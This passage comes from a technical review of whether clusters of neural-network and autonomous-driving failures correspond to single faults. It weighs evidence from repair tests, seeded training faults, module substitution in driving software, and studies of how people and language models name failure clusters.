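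The training data may explain some of the apparent repairs. Training images made up 1,173 of the 2,880 clustered failures for the 12-layer network and 2,191 of the 3,575 for ResNet20. Retraining on the original data gives the network another chance to learn these images, and the description of the test doesn't mention removing them from the groups used to measure accuracy. If they stayed in, some of the images counted as repaired, both in the retrained cluster and elsewhere, were ones the network had just been trained on.

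Random variation in training could also explain why a cluster has fewer errors after retraining. A network trained twice on the same data usually makes somewhat different errors, especially on borderline inputs. The clusters contain only inputs that the original network got wrong, so retraining can correct some by chance but can't make any worse.

The later studies are consistent with both explanations. In the experiments by Tambon and colleagues, whose clusters contained no training images, accuracy on other clusters was only 7% to 10% for pictures. Zhang and colleagues clustered failures from test sets and still found 21% accuracy on other clusters for handwritten digits. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate either explanation. Retraining on the original data alone would directly estimate both effects together. If that raised accuracy to 28%, the part of the gain specific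 to the retrained cluster would be about 37 percentage points for the 12-layer network, not 65.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that retraining on one cluster fixes the fault in that cluster but not the faults in the others. Their results support only the weaker claim that it fixes more of that cluster's fault than of the others. Retraining on one cluster of Android apps corrected 42% of the failures in other clusters. In the study by Tambon and colleagues, retraining DistilBERT on one cluster of film reviews corrected 55% of the failures in other clusters. Premise D looks doubtful for DistilBERT unless most of those failures would have disappeared anyway.

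### Repairs that cause new failures

A programmer would also check that a repair hasn't broken anything else. The repair tests measure accuracy only on former failures, so a network could pass while making new mistakes on inputs it used to get right. For example, if retraining made a network label more animals as cats, it would correct the misclassified cats but might start to misclassify dogs.

Keeping the original training data is supposed to prevent this, but doesn't always. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector of malicious apps on small selections of 50 to 200 apps. They then tested it on the unselected apps, a mix from 2018 and from 2017, the year of its training data. On average, accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points when they retrained on the selection alone and by 3.8 points when they included the original data. The selections mixed failures with correct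 answers, so the experiment did not test repair, but it shows that retraining can make a network worse overall even when the original data are included.

The repair tests still offer some support for premise D. Retraining improved some clusters more than others, so its effects were at least partly local. This is necessary but not sufficient for removing causes separately.

### Small clusters

The test requires each cluster to have enough failures both to retrain the network and to measure the result. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose the ten largest clusters because many others were too small. The 12-layer network's 187 clusters average about 15 failures each, so 15% of a typical cluster is only about two images. The test therefore covered about 5% of the clusters, while the fault count includes all of them.

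Even the largest clusters can leave few inputs for testing. Tambon and colleagues report accuracies of 38.89% and 94.44% for two clusters of generated pictures. These figures are consistent with 7 and 17 correct answers out of 18, or six held-out images in each of three splits. At that size, one lucky answer raises accuracy by more than five percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the bias towards large clusters by picking clusters at random, but three per dataset is a small sample. On the film reviews, the results for the retrained cluster ranged from 56% to 98%.

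Small clusters still matter for safety because one may contain a rare hazard. With a simulator, engineers could generate more images like those in a cluster, as SEDE does. The repair test could then use these new images, provided the model fails on them for the same reason as on the originals.

### Retraining to improve accuracy

HUDD and SAFE also use clusters for retraining, but they use every cluster at once, to improve the whole network rather than to test each one. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite these experiments as earlier validation of the clustering approach, then describe their own test as finer-grained.

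HUDD starts from a pool of new, unlabelled images (72,500 for the gaze network). It matches each image to the cluster that contains the failure with the most similar heatmap, and accepts the closest matches until each cluster has filled its quota, which is larger for larger clusters. Engineers then label the accepted images (1,615 for gaze). HUDD duplicates images until every cluster has the same number, and retrains the network on these images and the original data.

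Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two baselines that label the same number of randomly chosen images. One baseline retrains on all of them, and the other retrains only on those the network gets wrong. Attaoui and colleagues made the same comparison with SAFE. The table gives average accuracy over ten repetitions, and the baseline figures come from the HUDD study.

| Network's task | Before retraining | Better random baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
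|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

HUDD beat its better baseline by 0.30 to 2.08 percentage points. SAFE beat HUDD by 0.10 to 3.94 points, and the better baseline by 0.47 to 5.34. The SAFE study lists a higher baseline for eyeglasses, 97.04%, which would reduce SAFE's smallest lead over the baseline to 0.10 points. These gains are useful because each method needs about the same amount of labelling. But most of the improvement over the original networks came from having more data. For face landmarks, random images added 28.84 points and HUDD added 30.24.

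HUDD's extra gain doesn't show that its clusters correspond to faults, because choosing images that resemble known failures could help even if the boundaries between clusters were arbitrary. HUDD matches a new image to the nearest individual failure. The boundaries affect only the quotas and the duplication, so quite different clusters might lead to a similar selection. One could test this by choosing the images closest to any known failure, without using clusters. If accuracy rose just as much, the clusters would have contributed nothing to the repair.

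SAFE's lead over HUDD has a similar problem. Attaoui and colleagues attribute the lead to how SAFE chooses images. It picks those near a cluster's core points, which follow the cluster's shape, while they say HUDD uses the cluster's centre. However, the HUDD paper describes matching images to the nearest failure, which also follows a cluster's shape. SAFE also uses different features, which may make it better at finding new images on which the network will fail.

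## Defects of known origin: seeded faults and component substitution

In the repair test, researchers infer a fault from the effects of retraining. A stricter approach is to put a known defect into the system, or locate one by intervening in it, and then check whether the failures it causes form one group. Altering test images doesn't qualify, because the network stays the same. SpotCheck came closer by mislabelling training images, but each of its faults affected a single visible category of drawings. Many real faults aren't tied to a category. For example, if an engineer sets the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights) far too low, the network may fail on all sorts of inputs.

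### Seeded training faults

In mutation testing, researchers make small changes to a program and check whether its tests detect them. DeepCrime, which Humbatova and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this for neural networks. It can make 24 kinds of change, which Jahangirova and colleagues trace to 793 real faults. Some changes damage the training data, for example by replacing labels, adding noise or deleting examples. Others alter the training procedure, such as by lowering the learning rate. DeepCrime then trains the network from scratch, so the fault affects what the network learns, as a real one would.

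Seeded faults are useful because real ones are hard to recreate. Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce 165 real faults and succeeded with 86. However, DeepCrime makes only one change at a time, while real faults often involve several, so Jahangirova and colleagues suggest applying it repeatedly to create combinations.

Because accuracy varies from one training run to the next, researchers train both the original network and the faulty version many times. A test set exposes the fault if the two groups of accuracies differ significantly and by more than a small amount.

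### How TopoMap divides the inputs

De Vita and colleagues used DeepCrime to evaluate TopoMap, a method that clusters all of a task's inputs, including those the network handles correctly. Like SAFE, it does not use the tested network, so one map works for every network that performs the task. They built maps for six tasks: recognising digits, small photographs, speakers and news topics, and estimating steering angles and gaze directions.

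TopoMap tries several combinations of dimensionality reduction and clustering. For algorithms that need the number of clusters in advance, it starts with one cluster per class and labels each cluster with the most common class among its training inputs. It then checks how well these labels predict the classes of the test inputs, and adds clusters until the predictions stop improving much. TopoMap therefore chooses the number of clusters from the task's classes, without using any information about faults.

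To choose between maps, TopoMap trains a second network to predict each original input's cluster. It calculates the network's accuracy for every pair of clusters, giving both clusters equal weight. (If one cluster has 100 inputs and the other has 10, always guessing the larger one scores 50% instead of 91%.) It keeps the map whose hardest pair has the highest accuracy.

The selection method favours clusters with recognisable differences, but it doesn't show that their boundaries are natural. A classifier could learn to separate people taller than 170 centimetres from shorter people, although the population has no gap at that height. The map of small photographs may be divided in the same way. The classifier reached 92% accuracy on its hardest pair, yet the silhouette index was only 0.02, so the clusters are barely separated. The selection method therefore offers little support for premise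 C.

People found the clusters harder to tell apart than TopoMap's classifier did. De Vita and colleagues recruited 80 participants online, half for digits and half for photographs. For each pair of clusters, participants saw 15 examples per cluster and then assigned new images to one or the other. They were right 67% of the time for digits and 62% for photographs, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier averaged 92% and 86%, although it had learned from far more examples. For digits, pairs that were hard for the classifier also tended to be hard for people, with a correlation of 0.74. For photographs, the correlation was 0.35 and not quite statistically significant.

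### How many clusters expose a seeded fault

For each seeded fault, the team trained 20 original and 20 faulty networks. They marked every test input that the faulty networks got wrong more often than the originals did. They then ranked the clusters by their share of marked inputs and combined them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the combined set exposed the fault. For comparison, they drew random sets of the same size.

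| Task | Clusters in the map | Share of test inputs needed | Faults exposed by random sets of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90 | 2.5% | 42% |
| Small photographs | 40 | 5.0% | 74% |
| Speakers | 40 | 3.6% | 49% |
| News topics | 138 | 10.1% | 41% |
| Steering angle | 9 | 30.3% | 88% |
| Gaze direction | 27 | 4.0% | 99% |
| Average | | 9% | 65% |

The selected clusters exposed 100% of these faults, but only because the team kept adding clusters until they did. The team also chose the clusters, but not the random sets, after seeing which inputs the fault affected. Even meaningless clusters would show some concentration of affected inputs. For one kind of fault, a changed batch size (the number of examples per training step), about 1.5% of all the digit images were marked, compared with 7.5% of those in the selected clusters. If the same images were split at random into 90 equal groups,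 the group with the most marked images would probably have about 5% marked. A fairer comparison would rank random groups in the same way and combine them until they exposed the fault.

Other faults are concentrated in the selected clusters far beyond chance. In one digit experiment, DeepCrime duplicated one class's training images and labelled the copies as another class. 97% of the images in the selected clusters were marked, compared with 12% of the whole test set.

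Even so, most of that fault's effects were outside the selected clusters. About 1,220 of the 10,000 test images were marked, but the selected clusters contained only about 230 images in total. The other 1,000 or so marked images would fill at least nine more clusters of average size. Contrary to premise A, the fault's failures were spread over about ten or more clusters, although a few were enough to reveal it.

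Different faults also affected the same clusters. One digit cluster was among those selected for 67% of the seeded faults, and 23 of the 90 clusters exposed 92% of the faults. De Vita and colleagues see this overlap as an advantage, since a tester can reuse these clusters to look for many kinds of fault. For anyone who wants to treat each cluster as one fault, the overlap is evidence against premise B. These clusters may simply contain difficult images, on which any weakening of the network shows first.

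TopoMap clusters successes as well as failures, so these results are not a direct test of failure clustering. A pipeline that clustered only the failures, or used the network's internal activity, might separate the faults better.

### How realistic the seeded faults are

In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared seeded faults with 86 real ones, 19 in training data and 67 in training programs. They seeded new faults into the repaired version of each using DeepCrime and DeepMutation++, a tool that alters networks after training. They trained each version five times and scored each test input by the share of runs in which the original network was right and the faulty one wrong.

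If s is an input's score for the seeded fault and r its score for the real fault, the two measures of realism are

coupling = Σ min(s, r) / Σ s

overlap = Σ min(s, r) / Σ max(s, r)

Suppose four images score 1, 0.6, 0 and 0 for the seeded fault, and 1, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 for the real one. The smaller of each image's two scores add up to 1.2, and the larger add up to 3.4. The seeded fault's scores add up to 1.6. Coupling is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, and overlap is 1.2/3.4 ≈ 0.35. The real fault reproduces most of the seeded fault's failures but also causes many others.

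The real data showed a similar pattern. Most of DeepCrime's changes had a median coupling above 0.5, and the highest was about 0.6. Median overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. On both measures, DeepCrime's faults were significantly more realistic than faults made after training. Overlap was lower for real faults in the training data than for real faults in programs.

Ahmed and colleagues applied every suitable change to each repaired version, so most comparisons were between different kinds of fault. A real mistake in the choice of loss function, for example, might be compared with a seeded shortage of training data. The low overlap therefore doesn't mean that a seeded labelling error differs greatly from a real one.

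This makes the coupling result more worrying for failure clustering. If half of one fault's failures also occur under a different fault, the inputs alone often aren't enough to identify the fault. But part of the coupling may arise simply because a severe fault can make a network fail on almost everything, which reproduces the failures of any other fault.

### The same crash from four different modules

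Driving systems often consist of separate modules. Perception detects objects, prediction estimates where they will go, localisation works out the car's position, planning chooses a path and speed, and control operates the steering and brakes. A defect in any of them can cause a collision.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai et al., 2024) describes a collision with a car in front that could have any of four causes. Perception might miss the car, prediction might not forecast its sharp braking, planning might not respond to the braking, or control might apply the brakes too late.

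A clustering method that uses only the cars' movements would probably put all four crashes together. In Dynasto's event codes, each crash could be 0, 7, 0, 999, meaning the car ahead slows down and the tested car hits it. If the first three defects all leave the tested car travelling at full speed, its movements are identical and no distance between traces can separate them. The control defect might stand out, because late braking reduces the speed at impact. But dynamic time warping, which ignores differences in timing, could hide part of that difference.

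Records from inside the system contain more information:

| Faulty module | Car detected | Braking predicted | Braking planned | Brakes applied in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | No | No | No | No |
| Prediction | Yes | No | No | No |
| Planning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first "no" in each row identifies the faulty module. Later ones are consequences, since a planner can't respond to a car that perception never reported. A clustering algorithm isn't given this order. If distance is the number of columns that differ, consecutive rows are at distance 1, and an algorithm that links failures at that distance would chain all four into one cluster. Real recordings are also much more complex than this table, since a single planning message can contain more than a thousand numbers.

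*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual software methods struggle with such systems. Small errors in one module can surface much later in another. Most modules also run during every drive, so a record of which code ran covers much of the program whether or not the car crashes. Only 15 papers on debugging these systems met the study's criteria.

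### Replacing one module at a time

Wan and colleagues identify the faulty module by testing what would have happened if it had worked perfectly. A simulator has data on every object's current position and future path, so it can supply ideal outputs for perception, prediction and localisation. For control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. If replacing a module with its ideal version removes the violation, the tool attributes the violation to that module.

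Nobody has a planner that always finds the best path, so the tool cannot replace the planning module with an ideal version. It therefore begins by replacing all the other modules with ideal versions at once. If the car still crashes, planning caused the crash. Otherwise, the tool replaces the other modules one at a time until the crash no longer happens.

The tool then searches for the faulty message. In perception, for example, it looks for the last moment when switching to ideal output would still have prevented the crash. The car never repeats a drive exactly, so it matches messages from different runs by the car's position, speed and acceleration.

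The team tested the tool on Baidu's Apollo software with eight real bugs and about 40 injected errors. The injected errors covered all five modules and five kinds of collision, such as hitting a pedestrian or a parked vehicle. The tool identified the right module every time and the right message in all but one case. Each analysis took at most about 20 minutes, while an experienced researcher could need half a day or more to understand one drive.

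The perfect score is less impressive given how the tool was tested. Seven of the eight real bugs were in planning, so a tool that always blamed planning would have scored 88% on them. The team injected errors by corrupting a module's output, and for every module except planning, the ideal version overwrites exactly that output and so removes the error. The tool might do less well with more real bugs outside planning. The team searched 9,711 accepted code changes but could reconstruct only six suitable bugs, and took the other two from an earlier study.

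The method also assumes that only one module is at fault. Wan and colleagues argue that two independent faults would very rarely cause the same violation, but one module's error can also expose another's weakness. They discuss a fatal collision in which an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The software kept changing its classification of her, which erased the history of her movements, so it predicted her path wrongly. Either correct perception or correct prediction might have saved her. If each replacement alone prevented the crash, the tool would attribute the crash to perception only because it tests that module first.

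An ideal module can also do more than any real one. Suppose the simulator reports a pedestrian who is hidden behind a van. The car now avoids her, and the tool attributes the crash to perception, although no sensor could have detected her. Substitution shows that better information would have prevented the crash, but that isn't always evidence of a defect.

### Changing the scene and the software

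*ROCAS* describes a tool that reruns an accident in simulation, without ideal modules, while changing both the physical scene and the software. According to Shaw and colleagues, it isolates the objects that triggered the accident, then looks for the module whose output first departs from that of a reference run.

Engineers use the two kinds of change to find different things, the trigger of a failure and the fault in the software. *ROCAS* gives the real example of a Tesla that braked suddenly because it mistook a stop sign pictured on a billboard for a real one. If engineers remove the billboard in a simulation and the car no longer brakes, they have found the trigger. But billboards are common and harmless, so removing them is not a remedy. To find the fault, the engineers need a software change that prevents the braking while the billboard is still there.

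A cluster of failed drives past billboards would show engineers what triggers the failures, but not whether one software change would fix them all. Engineers would need to know that before calling the cluster one fault.

### Varying a crash while keeping its cause

Researchers can also use a fault found in one drive to create a group of failures with a known cause. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) attempts this with violations in Autoware, an open-source driving system. A language model writes an account of what caused the original violation, then suggests changes to the weather, the route or the other road users that should preserve that cause. Fixed rules turn the suggestions into simulations.

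In one example, the car collides with another road user whose path conflicts with its own. A variant in which the car runs a red light instead has lost the original cause. A variant that also ends in a collision may not preserve the cause either, because the collision might happen for a different reason. Cao and colleagues therefore require a variant to have the same critical interaction and the same sequence of events leading to the violation. Two doctoral students helped judge this from videos and recordings, and sorted the variants into three groups: cause strictly preserved, partly preserved or borderline, and not preserved.

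The team created 360 variants from 30 violations and reviewed 180 of them by hand. The car committed some violation in 94 of those 180, and the reviewers judged the cause strictly preserved in 65 of those 94. About three in ten violations therefore failed the strict test, even though the researchers were trying to keep the cause the same. Automatically grouped violations, which nobody designed to share a cause, could easily be more mixed.

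A simpler method, which gave the language model only a summary of the scenario and the type of violation, preserved the cause in 53 of 180 variants. The difference between 65 and 53 is not statistically significant (p = 0.104). With partly preserved causes included, the totals were 99 and 80, a significant difference (p = 0.011). Both p-values may be too low, because the calculation treats the 180 variants as independent even though they come from only 30 violations.

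The "root cause" in this test describes how the violation developed, which is closer to a detailed failure scenario than to a defect. Two drives could pass the test even if perception failed in one and control in the other. A stronger test would be to repair the defect behind the original violation and rerun the variants. Any variant that still ended in a violation would have at least one other cause.

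People's judgements of causes can also differ widely. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) used language models to explain 12 past incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Two experts compared the three highest-ranked explanations for each incident with the known repair. One expert found an acceptable explanation in 4 of the 12 cases and the other in 9. The system found the faulty file in 10 cases, which was easier to check because the repair shows which file was at fault.

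### Scoring failure clusters against known faults

De Vita and colleagues used seeded faults but clustered all inputs, while Wan and colleagues identified the faulty modules but didn't cluster the violations. Combining these approaches would directly test whether failure clusters match faults.

Researchers could seed three faults in a network at once, such as a shortage of dark pictures, wrong labels on pictures of sunglasses, and a low learning rate. They would also train networks with every smaller combination of the three, including none. That makes eight versions, or 160 training runs if each version needs 20. They would attribute a failure of the network with all three faults to one fault if removing that fault alone usually corrected it. Some failures could not be attributed to a single fault because either of two faults was enough to cause them. Researchers could identify these cases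 using the versions with only one fault.

The researchers would then cluster the failures of one network that had all three faults. Using a single network matters for methods such as HUDD because heatmaps from separately trained networks aren't directly comparable. If the clusters match the faults, most failures in each cluster should come from one fault, and the failures from each fault should fall into few clusters. The clusters should also separate the faults better than groups based only on the true and predicted labels. The low learning rate would be a particularly hard case, since its failures might have nothing visible in common.

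For driving, the errors that Wan and colleagues injected allow a small version of this test. They include the same perception error in four kinds of collision, and errors in perception, prediction, planning and control that all lead to a collision with a vehicle in front. Researchers could cluster the recorded drives and check whether the groups match the kind of collision or the faulty module. Clusters based on the vehicles' movements would probably match the kind of collision.

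## Recognition: whether people can name the cause a cluster shows

Even if every failure in a cluster comes from one fault, an engineer still has to work out what the fault is, usually by looking at a few of the images. This can involve noticing that the images look alike, describing what they share, and diagnosing what makes the system fail on them, but only the last of these is root-cause analysis.

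Matching images to a cluster, describing the cluster and naming the cause of its failures are separate abilities. TopoMap's participants matched new images to the right one of two clusters about two-thirds of the time, without having to describe either. An engineer can also accurately describe a cluster by a feature unrelated to the failures.

### The user study behind SAFE

Attaoui and colleagues assume that an engineer needs to inspect only five images per cluster. The evidence for this is an online questionnaire that 19 PhD students completed. If five images are enough, someone using SAFE would typically inspect 1% to 26% of the failing images, depending on the network.

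Each student saw three random sets of images, of 5, 10 and 15, from SAFE clusters for three different networks. Students ticked what the images had in common on a list of sentences such as "The eyes are abnormally open", or chose "None of the above". The researchers had written a sentence for each unsafe value, a simulator setting at which they expected a network to fail. An answer was correct if it matched the likely cause the researchers had worked out for the cluster.

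The students were right 89% of the time with 5 images, 84% with 10 and 74% with 15. With so few participants, the decline could be due to chance, and the true rate for 5 images could be from about 67% to 99%. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that larger sets require more concentration and are more likely to include an image that doesn't fit.

The questionnaire tested whether students could recognise the right description of a set of images, which is easier than writing one. The researchers had already done the diagnosis when they decided which conditions were unsafe. A student who saw that the faces were turned to the left got credit for finding the cause of the errors, but could have given the same answer without knowing that a network had failed on those images. The study also included no sets of unrelated failures, for which the right answer would have been "None of the above", so it did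 not measure how often people find a common feature where there isn't one.

Five images may be enough to see what most of a cluster has in common. But if a tenth of a large cluster shows a different hazard, a random sample of five will include no images of that hazard 59% of the time.

### Guessing where an object detector fails

In a stricter study, *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues checked people's explanations against a network's behaviour. They trained the network to detect objects in everyday photographs, then ran two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on pictures of five kinds of object, such as giraffes and broccoli. Each method supplied 20 groups of images. As a baseline, the team drew another 20 groups at random from the images in which the network had missed the object.

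The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. For each group they viewed, they saw 20 images with red borders around the network's errors and wrote one description of where they thought the network did badly. They didn't know which method had produced the group. Three participants described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

For each description, the team searched the test set for up to 40 matching images. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical images of the same object. They found enough images to check 136 descriptions.

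| Source of the groups | Images that fitted the description, of 20 | Correct descriptions | Correct under two other ways of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% and 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% and 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% and 89% |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could be due to chance. How many images a description fitted had almost no relation to whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

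Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods look for errors, so a group can leave out similar images that the network handled correctly. People also interpreted the same images differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and all three descriptions differed for 30%.

The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on the images used for checking. The team's search software favoured clear, typical views. The network found broccoli in 88% of typical broccoli pictures, but only 58% of all broccoli pictures. The share of correct descriptions fell from 51% to 37% when the team used all pictures of the object for comparison, then rose to 68% when they also changed how they searched for images that fitted each description. The three sources ranked in the same order throughout.

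Even a correct description in this study may not identify the cause of the failures. All three participants described one group as broccoli on pizza. If the network does miss broccoli on pizza more often, the cause could be the pizza, or it could be that the broccoli pieces are small or partly covered by cheese.

### Testing a description on new inputs

To test whether a named feature causes the failures, an engineer can collect new inputs with and without it and compare the failure rates. The two sets should be alike in everything else that might matter, such as lighting and head angle.

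In an invented example, a network fails on 40% of pictures in which the driver's head is turned far to one side, and on 5% of other pictures. Glasses do not affect the failure rate. The test set has 2,000 pictures. A quarter show turned heads, and 40% of the drivers wear glasses, whichever way they face. The network fails on 200 pictures of turned heads, including 80 with glasses, and a pipeline that groups pictures by appearance puts those 80 in one cluster. An engineer who sees glasses in every picture in the cluster might reasonably conclude that reflections on the lenses cause the failures.

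New pictures would correct this mistake:

| Feature tested | Failures with the feature | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 55 of 400 | 55 of 400 |
| Head turned far to one side | 160 of 400 | 20 of 400 |

The pictures with and without glasses need to be matched on other features, such as head position. If the pictures with glasses came from vehicles whose camera is off to one side, half of them might show turned heads. The network would then fail on 90 of the 400 pictures with glasses, compared with 55 of the 400 without, and glasses would wrongly appear to be a cause. A simulator makes matching easier because it can draw the same face with and without glasses. The test of SEDE's rules also used new images, but it compared them with random images rather than matched ones.

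A feature that passes this test is a genuine failure scenario, though the engineer still has to find the fault behind it.

### Names written by language models

Many recent tools use a language model to name clusters, and the same distinction between description and diagnosis applies to those names. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out that a sentence can describe a cluster of difficult images without explaining why they are difficult. Their method compares each difficult cluster with the most similar easy one and favours sentences that fit only the difficult cluster. If both clusters show dogs in snow but only the difficult images were taken at dusk, the method favours a sentence that mentions dusk over one that mentions only snow.

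They also score description and diagnosis separately. The description score measures how many of a cluster's images a sentence fits. The other score measures how often the chosen sentences pick out images on which the system does worse than average, which is closer to diagnosis, although the images aren't matched.

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs driving software that plans a path directly from camera video. The team had experts write reasons for each of 27 failures. GPT-4o, a language model, reduced the reasons to keywords, which the team merged into 32 and grouped with K-means. GPT-4o then named the three groups "Foreground", "Background" and "Weather". For each new failure, it chooses among these names and writes a more specific cause, which guides the generation of artificial training videos. All three names refer to the scene, so this step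 steers GPT-4o away from identifying faults in the planner itself.

CorrectAD checked its written causes by measuring how close their wording was to the experts'. This can't detect a mistake that the experts share. In a published example of a failure in the rain, the experts' explanation and the system's both give a slippery road as a cause. But CorrectAD defines a failure as a planned path, calculated from a recorded drive, that comes too close to another road user. No car drives the planned path, so a slippery road can't cause the failure. Poor visibility, which the system also mentions, could be a cause.

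A wrong explanation can still lead to useful training data. Videos of rain might help the planner regardless of whether the problem was grip or visibility. The average collision rate was 0.31% with artificial videos but no analysis of causes, and 0.19% with both videos and analysis. Ma and colleagues report that CorrectAD corrected 62.5% of failures on a public dataset, but their counts show a fall from 22 failures to 14, or 36%. The 62.5% seems to be the share of the previous round's failures that remained in the last round, 10 of 16.

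*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* gives similar evidence. A second language model judged that the proposed causes agreed with experts' reasons for 76% of simulated robot failures but only 57% of real ones. When the team used the named groups to decide where to collect more training data for an indoor robot, its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. Collecting the same amount of data evenly reduced it only to 34%. The names were useful for choosing data, but the experiment used them all together and didn't test whether any one of them identified a cause. The team warns that the models can produce "plausible but incorrect explanations".

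### Names that a tool tests for itself

Some newer tools try to reject bad names automatically. In *GH-ESD*, a study from Apple (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes conditions under which an object detector might fail. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits a condition, including objects the detector handled correctly. *GH-ESD* keeps the condition if errors become more common as the fit improves.

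The check kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks". It rejected "very distant cars", which sounds just as plausible, because the errors showed no consistent trend. The check uses existing images, so the objects it compares may also differ in other ways. It also looks only at objects that fit the condition fairly well and keeps the steepest trend it finds among small groups of them, which could let some names pass by chance. The team got similar results with a stricter statistical test.

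In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) come closer to the test on new inputs. Their agent, a language model that can run experiments, suggests a feature that a vision system might rely on. Image-generating software then makes new pictures with and without the feature. If the system's scores for the two sets aren't clearly different, the agent revises its suggestion and tries again, for up to ten rounds. In one case, the agent first suggested that a system recognised teddy bears by educational settings. The new pictures didn't support this, so it changed its explanation to a child interacting with the bear.

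The agent also found that YOLOv8, a widely used detector, relies on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. This could be dangerous where people cross elsewhere, but the agent measures changes in the detector's scores, not failures, and doesn't start from a cluster. The two sets of pictures may also differ in other ways, because the software generates each picture from a new description instead of editing one feature. Still, an engineer could use the same procedure to test the name of a failure cluster.

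*TRUE* (2026), which analyses language models' reasoning, includes similar requirements in its definition of a failure mode. A failure mode must be a condition that makes errors more likely and that researchers can change in a controlled way.

### Inspection time and the cost of a wrong story

At a minute per image, looking at five images from each of SAFE's 25 gaze clusters takes about two hours, while looking at all the failures takes more than 90. But this produces only 25 descriptions. Testing each with 800 new pictures, as in the glasses example, would require 20,000 pictures. If someone had to label them by hand at a minute each, that would take 333 hours, far longer than looking at every failure.

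The test can often be much smaller. About 30 pictures with turned heads and 30 without would usually reveal an effect as large as the one in the example. At that size, testing all 25 descriptions would take 25 hours. A simulator that labels its own pictures would remove most of that work. Small effects need more pictures, and even with 400 in each set, the test could easily miss a rise of two or three percentage points.

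Looking at every failure wouldn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, people did much better with Domino's groups than with random errors, so clusters can be a good source of suggestions about the cause. Asking several people to describe the same cluster separately would provide competing explanations to test.

How much an engineer should test a name depends on how they will use it. If the name only guides the choice of training images, a mistake wastes some labelling and should become apparent when the network improves less than expected. In a safety analysis, an engineer who wrongly blames glasses might add a camera that handles reflections better and record the hazard as resolved, while the network still misreads drivers who turn their heads.
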